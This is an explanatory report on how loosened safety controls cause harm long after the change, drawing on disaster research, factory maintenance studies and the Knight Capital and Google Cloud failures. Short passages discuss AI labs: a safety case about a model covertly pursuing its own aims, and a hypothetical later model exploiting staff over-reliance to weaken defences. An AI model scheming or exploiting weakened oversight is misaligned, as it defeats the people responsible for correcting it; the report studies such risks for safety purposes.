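# Delayed consequences of loosened controls: why safety erosion surfaces long after the change that caused it

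## What it means to loosen a control, and why the harm can come late

Organisations that run complex systems, from online shops to space launchers, protect them with controls. A control is anything that prevents, limits or reveals a failure, such as a code review, a test, a limit on who may change what, an alarm, or a rule for how an AI model should behave. Controls take time and money, so organisations often relax them. Any harm may take months or years to appear, and by then people tend to blame something more recent. Safety researchers have studied this pattern since the 1970s, mostly in transport, heavy industry and spaceflight, and some now look for it in AI companies.

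In an invented example, a software team at an online shop requires two people to review every change to its code. The second review slows releases and seldom finds anything serious, so the team drops it in January. In March a programmer makes a mistake in the code that refunds orders split across two payment cards, and the one remaining reviewer misses it. The shop does not yet accept split payments, so the mistake has no effect. A release in September lets customers split their payments, and the shop refunds several hundred people twice. Within a week the team withdraws the release, writes a test for split payments and starts requiring a manager's signature on every release. Nobody mentions the January change, and the team does not restore the second review.

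Dropping that review was a loosening, a term that covers removing a control, waiving it, narrowing its scope or making it less thorough. It also covers leaving a control unchanged while the system it guards becomes riskier. The lag is the time between a loosening and the first failure it contributes to, here about eight months. The trigger is the event immediately before the failure, here the September release.

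The team's verdict was a misattribution. The team blamed the failure on the wrong cause and, as often happens, picked the most recent and most visible change. The verdict had some basis, since the release did set off the double refunds and withdrawing it stopped them. But other mistakes that a second reviewer would have caught may have entered the code since January, and the team has no reason to look for them. The new test and the new signature are stacked fixes, remedies that people add before they know the effect of earlier ones. If the next few months pass without a failure, the team will not know which of the two helped, or whether either did.

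### Four sources of delay

The refund mistake was a dormant defect, a fault that has no effect until particular conditions trigger it. In a simpler example, an office stops its yearly drill of restoring files from backup, and some months later the backup program starts writing empty files. Everything looks normal until a disk fails. The lag depends on when the disk fails, not on how bad the fault is. For the same reason, a soak period, when a change runs on limited traffic before everyone gets it, catches a dormant defect only if the trigger occurs during that period.

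Other loosenings do damage from the first day, but in amounts too small to notice. A team that stops setting aside time to repair old code loses little in the first month, but every workaround makes the next change harder to check. Skill can also be lost gradually. In *System Effects*, which compares NASA's two space shuttle accidents, the sociologist Diane Vaughan describes how the agency shifted safety oversight to contractors to save money. NASA cut its own safety staff and lost expertise while the number of flights rose, and many of its technical experts ended up at desks supervising contractors' work. An AI version of this is so far hypothetical. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes how staff could come to over-rely on a current model, weakening the company's defences in a way that a later model exploits.

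Chance alone can also produce a long quiet spell, even when a loosening has raised the risk at once. Suppose serious incidents arrive at random, independently of one another, at an average rate of *r* per year. Cut a period of *t* years into *n* very short slices. The chance of an incident in any one slice is about *rt/n*, so the chance of getting through all of them cleanly is (1 − *rt/n*)ⁿ. As the slices get shorter, this approaches

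P(no incident in *t* years) = e^(−*rt*)

If loosening a control doubles the incident rate from one a year to two, the chance of six months without an incident is e^(−2 × 0.5) = e^(−1), or 37%.

| Length of period | Chance of no incident at one a year | Chance of no incident at two a year |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 78% | 61% |
| 6 months | 61% | 37% |
| 1 year | 37% | 14% |
| 2 years | 14% | 2% |

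Six clean months are therefore weak evidence that the loosening was harmless. A manager who initially thought the change was equally likely to have doubled the incident rate or left it alone should still put the chance of a doubling at 38% after those six months. A clean record is even weaker evidence when incidents are rarer. If the rate rises from one a decade to two a decade, the chance of a clean year is still 82%. Nor does an incident prove that the loosening did harm, because at the doubled rate half of all incidents would have happened anyway. These probabilities assume a steady rate and independent incidents. Real incidents often bunch together, which generally makes long clean spells more common for the same yearly average. The weakness of evidence from incidents is one reason safety staff want leading indicators, which are frequent early measures, such as near misses, that they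 expect to change before serious failures do.

Finally, a control can stay the same while everything around it changes, until an old exemption or an old test no longer fits. The European launcher Ariane 5 is the standard example. On its maiden flight, on 4 June 1996, the rocket veered off course about 40 seconds after the start of the flight sequence, broke up and exploded, according to the Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996). The fault lay in the inertial reference system, which tracks a rocket's position and motion. The system had flown on 57 successful launches of the older Ariane 4, but nobody had tested it for Ariane 5's different launch profile, Furniss reported for the aviation news service FlightGlobal. One of its functions, alignment, was needed only before lift-off but was allowed to keep running during the ascent, as it always had on Ariane 4 without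 causing harm. Ariane 5 accelerated faster and turned five times as quickly, and under those conditions the software failed and both the primary and the back-up computers shut down. The board's first recommendation, in ESA's *The Inquiry Board's Recommendations*, was to switch alignment off straight after lift-off and, more generally, to run no software in flight that the flight does not need.

A safety argument can go out of date in the same way. Google DeepMind argued in a safety case that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked the abilities it would need to cause severe harm by covertly pursuing aims of its own. Reviewers pointed out that some of those abilities make a product more useful, so the developer would be working to add them. They advised including an account of what observed behaviour would make the argument invalid.

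### How safety researchers have explained the lag

Barry Turner, a British sociologist, named this lag the "incubation period" in the 1970s after studying the public inquiries into three major disasters. The retrospective *Barry Turner* describes his sequence. An organisation begins with accepted beliefs about its hazards and precautions to match. During the incubation period, events that contradict those beliefs accumulate while people overlook or misread them. A precipitating event then exposes the gap between the beliefs and the actual hazards, and the disaster follows at once. Turner found that nobody acts in the meantime because staff brush aside complaints from outsiders, regulations fall out of date, and people are reluctant to fear the worst. He also described decoys, which are problems that absorb attention and so hide a bigger one, as the September release did in the invented case.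 He saw little value in searching for a final culprit, writing that "the nature of the last error is relatively unimportant" given how many other factors have accumulated before a disaster.

The psychologist James Reason (2000), in *Human error*, divided the causes of accidents into active failures and latent conditions. Active failures are the slips, mistakes and rule violations of people in direct contact with the system, and their effect usually passes quickly. Latent conditions come from decisions by designers, managers and procedure writers, though those decisions need not have been mistakes. They may make errors more likely, for instance through understaffing, or leave a lasting hole in the defences, such as an alarm that nobody trusts. They can lie dormant for years until they combine with an active failure and a local trigger. Reason pictured the defences as slices of Swiss cheese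 whose holes keep opening, closing and moving, so that harm gets through only when the holes in many slices line up. Investigators who look for individual fault often stop at the nearest unsafe act, which Reason attributed to blame being emotionally satisfying, legally convenient and in the interest of managers. They can then miss the latent conditions, which an organisation can find and repair before anything goes wrong, whereas the exact form of the next active failure is hard to foresee.

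Both accounts look for weaknesses that somebody introduced or failed to notice. *Disaster Incubation*, Chris Ansell's short comparison of these theories, reports that the safety theorist Sidney Dekker thinks this puts too much weight on the broken component. In *Risk management in a dynamic society* (1997), the Danish systems researcher Jens Rasmussen had already offered a model in which no component has to be broken. He pictured everyday work as movement inside a space with three edges: economic failure, unacceptable workload, and the limit of acceptable performance, beyond which accidents happen. Management pushes work away from economic failure, and staff look for ways to save effort. Both pressures push work towards the third edge. People constantly try small variations in how they work, and under these pressures their work will very likely move steadily towards that edge. This movement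 uses up what this report calls the safety margin, the distance between how a system is running and the point at which it fails.

Backup defences hide this movement. Rasmussen observed that in a system with several layers of protection, violating one of them "has no immediate, visible effect". How much one person can safely cut therefore depends on what people in other departments have already cut, which that person usually cannot see. His example was the capsizing of a ferry at Zeebrugge in Belgium, where separate decisions about the ship's design, cargo, passenger numbers, schedule and crew working patterns had together set up the accident. After that, ordinary variation in somebody's behaviour was enough to trigger it. He argued that if an extra safety measure had blocked that particular "root cause", another cause would very likely have triggered the accident at another time. If he was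 right, successive fixes may each block one trigger without restoring any of the safety margin. His model is easier to illustrate than to test. A computer simulation, *Modeling Rasmussen’s Dynamic Modeling Problem*, reproduces the drift he described, which suggests the idea is coherent, but a simulation built from his assumptions cannot show that real organisations behave the same way.

Vaughan asked how the drift looks to the people inside it. Rubber seals called O-rings kept hot gas from escaping between the segments of the space shuttle's booster rockets. They had been eroding for years before the shuttle Challenger broke apart in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Vaughan recalled in Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* that she went to the records expecting misconduct but found that engineers and managers had consistently followed NASA's decision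 procedures. She called this the normalization of deviance, in which a departure from expected performance gradually becomes acceptable to the people who deal with it. She describes three kinds of warning that failed to alarm anyone. Some were mixed, because a flight with damage would be followed by one with less or none, so engineers believed they had solved the problem. Some were weak, because the circumstances seemed too unusual to recur. Others became so routine that people took them as a sign the machine was working as predicted.

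Engineers made repeated fixes to the seals, and since the shuttle kept coming back, the fixes seemed to work. Before Challenger's last launch, NASA had flown 24 missions without such a loss. Engineers at the booster's manufacturer advised against launching below 53°F, but they lacked the data to persuade managers, and the shuttle lifted off at 36°F. In the vocabulary above, the cold morning was the trigger, and the loosening happened over years of reviews in which NASA accepted a little erosion each time as safe to fly. The top reviewers did not catch it because they depended on the project engineers for their information. Vaughan calls this effect structural secrecy, in which the way an organisation divides its work hides how serious a problem is, even when nobody is concealing anything. NASA changed its procedures afterwards, but some of those changes were later undone, and the agency never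 gave its new safety office the direct authority that the investigating commission had asked for. Seventeen years after Challenger, foam debris, another fault that engineers had long accepted, destroyed the shuttle Columbia.

Reason's and Vaughan's accounts are the easiest of these to use after a failure, because both give an investigator reason to look for records of particular decisions. Rasmussen's account is a reason not to expect too much from that search. An investigator can sometimes date the loosening, as with the January decision about code review, but in other cases there are only hundreds of small savings, and naming one of them as the origin would also be a misattribution.

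### Applying the idea to AI laboratories

Barkett, Graham and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* that the companies building advanced AI face the conditions that preceded Challenger, the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes in 2018 and 2019. They draw four mechanisms from earlier research on organisations.

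Production pressure makes safety work look like an obstacle, and over time the burden of proof shifts. Before Challenger, people who wanted to delay the launch had to show that it was unsafe. Barkett and colleagues see the same reversal in AI companies, where an evaluation may delay a release while competitors move ahead. False assurance from prior success means treating the absence of disaster as evidence of safety. When a model passes its evaluations and its release goes smoothly, the company takes this as confirmation that both the model and the tests are sound, and uses that as the baseline for the next, more capable model. This inference is weak when serious failures are rare, because months without one are likely even if the risk has grown.

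The idea of structural secrecy comes from Vaughan. At Three Mile Island, operators had grown used to handling small anomalies informally, and information that mattered for safety never reached the people who could have acted on it. In AI companies, the argument goes, safety researchers and the people who decide on releases work in separate parts of the organisation, under different incentives. The last mechanism is the erosion of independent oversight. Boeing employees did much of the safety analysis that the US aviation regulator nominally oversaw, and AI companies largely write, carry out and enforce the policies meant to restrain their own releases.

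The parallels are plausible, and the one about oversight is the most concrete, since anyone can look up who writes and enforces a company's safety policy. None of them shows that drift is happening, as Barkett and colleagues concede. They say that departures of safety staff and revisions of safety policies fit their account, but also fit one in which organisations are learning under difficult conditions. They add that AI companies know far more about these dangers than NASA or Boeing did at a comparable stage, though they doubt that awareness is enough while the structure stays the same. They suggest a test that can be run before any disaster, which is to follow successive versions of the companies' safety policies. Revisions should follow new information about safety if the companies are learning, but should follow competitors' moves and grow more permissive if deviance is becoming normal.

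The more serious weakness is in the choice of cases. Barkett and colleagues picked the three disasters because investigators had documented them so thoroughly, and documentation of that kind exists only after a catastrophe. As they acknowledge, the cases can show how drift works but not how often it leads to failure. The sociologist Charles Perrow had made the same complaint about accident investigations in general, which examine systems that failed and leave out similar systems that did not. Barkett and colleagues also cite a review of 33 studies that found drift in every industry it covered, from rail to healthcare, but that does not provide a failure rate either. If most organisations drift and few have disasters, drift on its own predicts disaster poorly. To estimate the odds, researchers would need the records of organisations that loosened similar controls and came to no harm, and those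 organisations have little reason to share them.

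## Why delayed results teach managers the wrong lesson

Managers who loosen a control usually judge the change by what happens next in their own organisation. If the benefit is immediate but the harm takes months to appear, the change can look good for long enough to become policy. Researchers have studied this mostly in factories, where the control was maintenance and the eventual harm was usually lost output, not an accident.

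### The capability trap

Much of the evidence comes from one American car maker. Repenning and Sterman (2002), in *Capability Traps and Self-Confirming Attribution Errors in the Dynamics of Process Improvement*, interviewed 56 people about two improvement programmes in a division that designed and made electronic components. One programme aimed to shorten the time products spent in the factory, and the other to speed up the design of new products. Before the factory programme, supervisors would not stop a machine for preventive maintenance because their managers checked output every day and punished anyone who missed a target. Design engineers skipped training and documentation for similar reasons. One of them said, "The only thing they shoot you for around here is missing product launch."

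Repenning and Sterman (2001), in *Nobody Ever Gets Credit for Fixing Problems that Never Happened*, describe the general mechanism, which they report seeing in almost every organisation they studied, across more than a dozen detailed cases. Output depends on the hours people spend working and on the capability of the process, meaning how much usable output each hour yields. Capability builds up through maintenance, training and the removal of faults. It drains away as machines wear and procedures go out of date. The trap then closes in five steps:

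1. Output falls short of a target. Managers press for more, and people cut their breaks and work overtime.
2. The extra hours run out, so people find more by skipping maintenance, training and documentation. Output rises at once, since a machine that nobody stops for maintenance keeps producing.
3. Capability does not drop yet. During this "grace period" the plant has higher output and a lower maintenance bill.
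4. Machines wear and faults accumulate. Breakdowns and defective parts take up more of the working day, and output sinks below the target again.
5. Managers press harder. Repairs now absorb so much time that even less remains for maintenance than before.

Skipping maintenance loosens a control, and the grace period before breakdowns increase is part of the delay in its consequences. The chemical company Du Pont had apparently been caught in a cycle of breakdowns and repairs for years when it compared itself with its competitors in 1991. It was spending 10–30% more on maintenance per dollar of plant value than the industry leaders, yet its plants were running 10–15% less of the time. Repenning and Sterman trace this kind of decline to the cost cuts that followed the 1973 oil crisis. A plant has to repair critical equipment when it breaks, so the cuts fell on preventive work. Breakdowns rose,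 and managers moved mechanics from prevention to repairs, which caused more breakdowns. To escape the cycle, a plant has to accept lower output for a while, because it must stop machines that are still working in order to maintain them.

The effect of a cut can also go unnoticed because conditions are still improving. Suppose a plant develops 10 new faults each month and repairs 16, so its backlog shrinks by 6. If managers cut repairs to 12 a month, the backlog still shrinks, by 2. A further cut to 8 makes it grow by 2 a month, but by then managers have already made one cut that seemed harmless.

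### How workers come to take the blame

People tend to look for a cause close to its effect in time and place. When a part is defective, they are more likely to blame the worker standing next to it than skipped maintenance, which may have happened months earlier in another department. Psychologists also describe a general tendency, called the fundamental attribution error, to explain behaviour by people's character and overlook their circumstances, though they still debate how fundamental it is. A manager who explains a shortfall this way will press staff harder, and the results that follow seem to prove the manager right.

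In an example from Repenning and Sterman, a manager needs six more productive hours a week from each person. Under pressure, people find two hours by cutting breaks and web-surfing and take the other four from training, experiments and process improvement. The manager sees the extra output but not where the hours came from, and credits all six hours to greater effort, three times the true figure. When output falls months later, the manager has no reason to suspect the earlier pressure and concludes that people are slacking again.

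Staff reinforce managers' mistake by hiding the work they skipped. Engineers at the car maker called their weekly progress meeting the "liar's club" because everyone claimed to be on schedule. When managers discover such shortcuts, they take them as proof that staff need closer supervision. Repenning and Sterman call this a self-confirming attribution error, in which the mistaken belief keeps producing evidence that seems to support it.

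The interviews fit this account. Leaders of the design programme blamed its failure on undisciplined engineers, and one extended the explanation to Western cultures in general. The engineers said they had no time to learn new tools while meeting the old deadlines. Neither group was neutral, and both were looking back on a programme that had already disappointed them.

The factory programme, by contrast, was a great success. Between 1988 and 1995 the average time to make a product fell from about fifteen days to less than one. The same executive led both programmes, and Repenning and Sterman attribute the different outcomes largely to delay. A product took at most a month to pass through the factory, so the first gains appeared quickly, before much else had changed, whereas a design project took more than three years. But engineers on the design pilots also lacked computers powerful enough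 to run the new software, and the first pilot relied on many unproven technologies. With only two programmes to compare, both in one company, we cannot separate the effect of delay from the effects of these other problems.

### A simulated manager who misjudges the delay

A simulation can make that separation. Rahmandad, Repenning and Sterman, in *Learning from Experience with Delayed Feedback*, built one for a 2002 conference, and the three returned to the subject in a journal article, *Effects of feedback delay on learning* (2009). In each period their simulated manager divides 100 units of a resource, such as staff hours, among three activities. In a factory these could be production, maintenance and process improvement. Each activity can take effect after its own delay, and the payoff at time *t* is

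P(t) = A₁(t − T₁)^(1/2) × A₂(t − T₂)^(1/3) × A₃(t − T₃)^(1/6)

Here A₁(t) is the amount given to the first activity at time *t*, and T₁ is the delay before it affects the payoff. The best steady division gives each activity a share equal to its exponent (50, 33.3 and 16.7 units), for a payoff of about 36.4. The task is deliberately easy. The payoff has a single smooth peak that never moves, and the manager sees the current payoff without error. Even an equal split yields 92% of the maximum.

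The manager also has a belief about how long each delay is, written τ₁, τ₂ and τ₃, and credits today's payoff to the amounts allocated that many periods ago. If τ₁ differs from the actual delay, T₁, the manager credits the wrong decision.

Rahmandad and colleagues tried four rules for learning from results. Under reinforcement, the manager puts more weight on allocations that seem to have preceded high payoffs, and slowly forgets old results. Under myopic search, the manager tries nearby allocations at random and moves towards any that beat the recent average. Under correlation, the manager checks whether the payoff has risen and fallen with each activity and adjusts accordingly. Regression is the most sophisticated rule, because the manager already knows the form of the payoff equation and only has to estimate the exponents from past data.

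| Learning rule | Share of maximum payoff reached with no delays | Percentage points lost per period of misjudged delay |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement | 93.8% | 0.7 |
| Myopic search | 97.4% | 1.2 |
| Correlation | 99.8% | 1.8 |
| Regression | 99.7% | 2.6 |

The middle column gives averages over 100 runs of 240 periods each. The last column comes from 3,000 runs in which the first activity's delay, the manager's belief about it and other settings varied at random. Its figures are only rough averages because many other factors affected the outcome.

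In another set of runs, the manager believed that all three activities worked immediately, but the first took up to 16 periods to work. As this delay lengthened, all four rules eventually did worse than picking a division at random and never changing it, which earns 74.5% of the maximum on average. Many of these managers also settled on a poor division and stopped experimenting.

Managers understandably give up on process improvement when its benefits take longer than they expect. Suppose a plant manager expects it to raise output within three months, but it takes a year. Three months after the manager moves production staff onto improvement work, output is still down because those people are no longer producing. The manager moves them back, output recovers, and the improvement work appears to have been a waste. Further cuts to improvement work raise output again until neglected equipment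 starts to fail. At that point, spending either more or less time on improvement seems to lower output, so the manager concludes that the current balance must be the best one.

A manager with correct beliefs about the delay can still learn the wrong lesson. By the time a result arrives, the manager has moved on to a different allocation, where the lesson may no longer apply. This matters most for the three rules that start with no information about the form of the payoff.

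Rahmandad and colleagues consider the objection that a learner with a false belief will obviously do badly, and that a sensible manager would question the belief. They reply that people find delays hard to recognise even with good information, that estimating a delay takes a great deal of data, and that a manager who has settled on a poor allocation gets no signal that a better one exists. The reply is reasonable but untested, because no manager in their model ever tries to learn the delay. The simulation does show that a misjudged delay is enough to prevent learning on a simple task, even if nobody is lazy or dishonest. It does not show how often real managers misjudge delays that badly.

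### Experiments with people

People running a simulated firm also tend to favour whatever brings quick results. In *Delays Impair Learning and Can Drive Convergence to Inefficient Strategies*, Rahmandad and Gary (2020) ran two experiments in which general participants and experienced managers chose strategies for a service firm. *Impact of Delays and Noise on Strategies and Performance*, a 2018 conference report on what appears to be an early version of the first experiment, describes the task in detail.

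Participants in that version played four practice rounds, setting pay and the structure of work for 24 simulated quarters in each. They then chose the strategy they thought would do best in the long run. They could succeed with a "low road" of cheap labour and simple, standardised jobs, which paid off soon, or a "high road" of higher pay and more complex work, which required spending first but was 50% more profitable in the end. The researchers recruited 859 people online, of whom 249 passed a strict test of attention and understanding and completed the task attentively. They randomly assigned each participant to short or long delays, and to results with or without random noise.

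Participants with long delays chose lower pay and simpler work, further from the most profitable strategy. Delay lowered the performance of their final strategy by an estimated 3,448 in the simulation's units, with a standard error of 1,007, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Noise lowered performance by an estimated 1,603, but this effect disappeared when delays were long. Still, delay, noise and personal characteristics such as education and work experience together accounted for only 7% of the variation in performance.

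In Rahmandad and Gary's published study, longer delays pushed both managers and general participants towards strategies with rapid returns. Delay and uncertainty could also make people stay with the strategy they had favoured at the outset. Managers were more confident in their prior beliefs, so they did worse than the other participants when the simulated firm did not work as they expected. In a firm that did match their expectations, the same confidence could have protected them from overreacting to a few bad quarters, so this does not make experience a handicap in general.

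Random assignment allows researchers to attribute a difference to the delay itself, which they could not do from interviews in one company. It is less certain how well the results apply to working life. Participants could practise on the same firm four times, which no manager can do, but they could not ask a maintenance engineer how long a neglected pump is likely to last, as a real manager can.

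### How stacked fixes get the credit

Delay distorts judgement about remedies as well. In an invented example, a manager removes a control at month 0, when the safety margin stands at 100. The margin then decays towards 40 with a time constant of six months, which means that it covers about 63% of the remaining distance every six months:

M(t) = 40 + 60e^(−t/6)

Each month there is one incident for every two points the margin falls short of 100. By month 7 the margin is about 59, a shortfall of about 41, so there are 21 incidents a month. The manager now identifies the removed control as the cause and restores it in full. The margin recovers as fast as it declined, so *s* months after the restoration the shortfall is about 41e^(−s/6).

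| Month | Shortfall | Incidents a month | Manager's action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | Removes the control |
| 3 | 24 | 12 | None |
| 7 | 41 | 21 | Restores the control |
| 10 | 25 | 13 | Adds a second fix |
| 13 | 15 | 8 | Adds a third fix |
| 16 | 9 | 5 | Credits the third fix |

In this example, the restored control produces the whole recovery, and the second and third fixes do nothing. But the manager gives the control little credit, because after two weeks the shortfall has dropped only from 41 to 38, and after three months incidents are still far above normal. Each later fix happens to come before a further fall in incidents. If the manager needs savings at month 16, and so keeps the third fix but removes the original control again, the shortfall is back up to about 29 within three months.

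A patient manager could in principle tell whether a later fix was helping. The restoration alone reduces the shortfall by 39% every three months, so only a faster fall would suggest that the fix was adding to it. But the manager would need to know the recovery time in advance. Random variation also makes the rate hard to measure, since a month with 13 expected incidents can easily produce 9 or 17.

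### Why treating symptoms lets a problem grow

Marais and Leveson, in *Archetypes for Organisational Safety*, compare delay to steering a ship through a narrow channel. The ship responds slowly to the rudder, so a helmsman under stress may think it isn't responding and turn the rudder further. When the ship finally turns, it heads for the opposite bank. This kind of over-correction does new harm, unlike the stacked fixes above, which were merely useless.

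The archetypes are recurring patterns of cause and effect that Marais and Leveson adapted from general management research to safety. In one, an organisation treats the symptoms of a problem but not its cause. If an aircraft's rudder fails after poor maintenance, the airline may improve its rudder maintenance procedures, which makes another rudder failure less likely. But if the mechanics did poor work because managers were pressing them to finish more jobs, other parts of the aircraft are still at risk. Fixing the rudder problem also makes it seem less urgent to look for that pressure. Marais and Leveson cite a study by Carroll and colleagues of accident investigations at nuclear plants, which found that teams tended to stop at a few immediate causes whose solutions were easy to carry out and acceptable to powerful people.

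A fix can also worsen the problem it was meant to solve. A plant might respond to frequent breakdowns by disciplining workers and writing more detailed maintenance procedures. Some skilled workers resent the closer supervision and leave. Others follow the procedures even where they are wrong, and most become less willing to report faults. Breakdowns continue, and the managers write still more procedures. Fear of punishment can greatly reduce reporting. When the US aviation regulator gave pilots immunity from prosecution for reporting near-collisions, the number of reports tripled, and when it withdrew the immunity, reports fell to about a sixth. A manager could easily mistake a fall like that for an improvement in safety.

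In another archetype, complacency, strict oversight reduces accidents until people see it as an unnecessary expense, and the organisation cuts inspections and training. As with the normalization of deviance, the period of few accidents that follows seems to confirm the decision. Marais and Leveson recommend monitoring risk continuously and setting the level of oversight by the long-term trend in risk. They offer the archetypes as a preliminary set for accident investigators. The archetypes are useful as a list of questions to ask after an accident, but they do not show how common each pattern is, and an investigator who already knows the outcome can make a diagram of loops fit almost any case.

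### When cutting corners does little harm

Many companies cut long-term investment without falling into the capability trap. In one large survey of senior executives, 78% admitted to giving up some long-term value for smoother earnings, and several accounting studies have found that companies that meet their earnings targets tend to perform better afterwards. *Making the Numbers?* (Rahmandad, Repenning and Henderson, 2014) tries to reconcile these findings with the trap. In their model, managers divide effort between earning revenue now and maintaining capability, and they shift effort towards revenue whenever it falls short. These shifts smooth revenue and do little lasting damage as long as capability stays above a tipping threshold, but once it drops below, each shift weakens capability further and the firm declines until it fails.

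A simplified version of their equations, with invented numbers, shows where the threshold comes from. Set healthy capability, *C*, at 1, with half of all effort going to production and half to upkeep. When capability falls, managers protect output by raising production's share of effort to

u = 0.5/√C

Capability then changes at a rate proportional to 2(1 − u) − C, where the first term is upkeep and the second is wear. They balance at C = 1 and again at about C = 0.38, which is the threshold. If a shock leaves capability at 0.5, production takes 71% of effort, but upkeep (0.59) still exceeds wear (0.50), so the plant recovers. If the shock leaves it at 0.3, production takes 91% of effort and upkeep (0.17) is less than wear (0.30), so capability keeps declining.

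Managers can't easily tell from output whether a plant will recover or fail. If output depends on the square root of capability times production effort, the plant that will recover is at 84% of its normal output and the one that will fail is at 74%. Managers at both plants have moved people from upkeep to production.

In the full model, tipping becomes more likely when managers react more strongly to a shortfall and when swings in demand are larger or last longer. The journal version by Rahmandad, Henderson and Repenning (2016) keeps the central result, that the same behaviour can be nearly harmless or ruinous depending on how close capability is to the threshold. As in Rasmussen's account, earlier cuts that did no harm may have moved the organisation closer to it. But managers who make modest cuts in a healthy organisation may be right to do so. The working paper suggests that most firms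 are above the threshold most of the time, but this is a judgement of plausibility, not a measurement. The model also concerns revenue, and nobody has shown that accident risk has a similar threshold.

### Letting people experience the delay

After Du Pont's 1991 comparison, a team under Winston Ledet, an experienced manager, modelled the company's maintenance problem and turned the model into a role-playing exercise called the Manufacturing Game. Players who only repaired breakdowns kept costs low for a while, but their plant then ran less and less of the time. Players who planned maintenance saw costs rise first and fall later. The exercise compressed months of plant operation into a few hours. About 1,200 people had taken part by the end of 1992.

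Repenning and Sterman report that direct maintenance costs fell by an average of 20% at plants that had adopted the programme by the end of 1993, and rose by 7% at 23 comparable plants that had not. The reliability of pumps, the programme's main target, also improved faster at participating plants. Unlike the learning model and the experiments, this evidence comes from real plants. But nothing indicates that Du Pont chose the plants at random, so those that adopted the programme may have been more ready to improve anyway.

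BP's oil refinery in Lima, Ohio, adopted the same exercise in 1994. Maintenance costs rose by 30% during the first six months, which could easily have ended the effort. Managers had already seen this early rise in the game and carried on. The average time between pump failures eventually rose from 12 months to 58. One team also stopped the refinery from burning off butane, which saved $1.5 million a year. The work took two weeks and cost $5,000, and team members had known how to do it for eight years.

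At Du Pont, a member of the modelling team predicted that managers would move people to other work as soon as the problems subsided, and that the problems would then return. Company-wide cost-cutting did later reduce staff and limit the programme's expansion.

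## Dormant code that waited for a trigger: Knight Capital in 2012 and Google Cloud in 2025

A dormant software defect may cause a failure without warning, whereas factory machines usually show signs of wear first. One such defect cost the stockbroker Knight Capital hundreds of millions of dollars in 2012, and another disrupted Google Cloud worldwide in 2025. Official accounts of both failures give the date of the original change, so the lag between change and failure is unusually easy to measure.

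### Knight Capital's retired order function

In 2012 Knight handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. On 1 August its software flooded the market with unwanted orders for about 45 minutes, and the company lost more than $460 million. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) investigated and published its findings in *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013). Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings.

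The failure happened in a program called SMARS, which split each customer's order into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. SMARS had once included a function called Power Peg. As the smaller orders went through, Power Peg counted the shares traded and stopped once it had filled the customer's order. Without that count, it would have kept trading indefinitely.

Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its live servers, where an order could still activate it. In 2005 Knight moved the counting function to an earlier point in SMARS so that another application could use it, which disabled the count inside Power Peg. Knight did not retest Power Peg after the move, which is understandable because the code was no longer in use.

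In the summer of 2012 Knight prepared for a new programme at the New York Stock Exchange, due to start on 1 August. Knight's programmers wrote new code for SMARS to replace Power Peg. They also reused a yes/no setting that had once switched Power Peg on. Setting it to "yes" would run the new function on servers with the new code, but would still run Power Peg on any server with the old code.

Knight installed the new code on a few servers at a time, starting on 27 July. A technician missed one of the eight servers. Knight had no written procedure requiring a second person to check the work, and nobody noticed the mistake. The staged installation did not expose it either, presumably because no orders for the programme could arrive before the programme opened.

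On 1 August seven servers handled the new orders correctly, and the eighth ran Power Peg. Another part of Knight's system detected that the customers' orders were complete but did not pass this to SMARS. Power Peg processed 212 customer orders and produced 4 million trades in 154 stocks, an average of nearly 19,000 per order. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy and had sold short about $3.15 billion of others. In 37 of the stocks, Knight's trades made up more than half the volume and the price moved by more than 10%.

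Staff had a chance to catch the problem before the market opened at 9:30. From about 8:01, an internal system sent a group of employees 97 e-mails that mentioned SMARS and described an error as "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them when they arrived. Even employees who read them might not have been alarmed, because Power Peg was supposed to be disabled.

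Knight's technology staff had to find the fault while the system was still sending out a flood of orders, and they had no procedure for when to disconnect it. In one attempt at a repair, they undid the latest change, which is a common first response to an outage and often the right one. They removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working. That code was the only thing keeping Power Peg from running on those servers, so further customer orders then triggered it there too.

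Other missing controls made the loss larger. Nothing compared the orders leaving SMARS with the orders entering it. The unexplained shares accumulated in an account with a $2 million limit, but no automatic control enforced it. The monitoring screen did not display limits or raise alerts, and it fell behind when trading was heavy.

Knight also had an earlier warning in October 2011, when one of its trading desks mistakenly used test data to generate live prices, which cost the company nearly $7.5 million. Knight restricted that system to market hours, made it stop quoting after a trade and added an item to a checklist. It did not consider whether its other systems could also send wrong orders. The SEC criticised Knight for changes "designed to prevent the exact problem at hand from recurring".

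The SEC found that a simple second check of the installation, or a monitoring procedure that covered the e-mails, could have prevented the failure. Retesting Power Peg in 2005 could have revealed that the count no longer worked. The SEC (2013) announced that Knight had agreed to pay $12 million in the first enforcement action under a 2010 rule on brokers' risk controls.

The 2005 mistake came very close to doing no harm. If the technician had updated the eighth server, Knight would have replaced Power Peg everywhere, and probably nobody would have learned that it was broken. Other companies have presumably deleted dangerous old code without knowing it was dangerous, and nobody investigates those cases.

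### Google Cloud's untested quota check

Google Cloud rents computing services to other companies, whose programs reach them through interfaces called APIs. Its Service Control system checks that each request has permission and stays within the customer's quota. On 12 June 2025, Service Control crashed in every region. The outage affected Gmail, Google Drive, Spotify and some services of the internet company Cloudflare, according to TechRadar's *We know what caused the recent massive Google Cloud outage* (2025). Google published a full report within two days, and Ventrata, a Google Cloud customer, reproduces it on its status page, *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025).

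Google had added code to Service Control on 29 May to run extra quota checks. The code lacked adequate error handling, so a blank where data should have been would crash the whole program. It also lacked a feature flag, a switch that lets engineers turn on a new function for a few projects at a time, starting with the company's own.

Google released the code one region at a time to catch faults before they spread. But the faulty part ran only in response to a particular kind of policy change, and no such change occurred during the rollout. Each region appeared healthy because it had never run the faulty code.

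At about 10:45 a.m. Pacific time on 12 June, an automated update added a quota policy with unintended blank fields. Quotas apply worldwide, so Google's databases copied the policy to every region within seconds. Service Control read the policy, crashed, restarted and crashed again. Google had released the code gradually but had no similar precaution for the data the code read.

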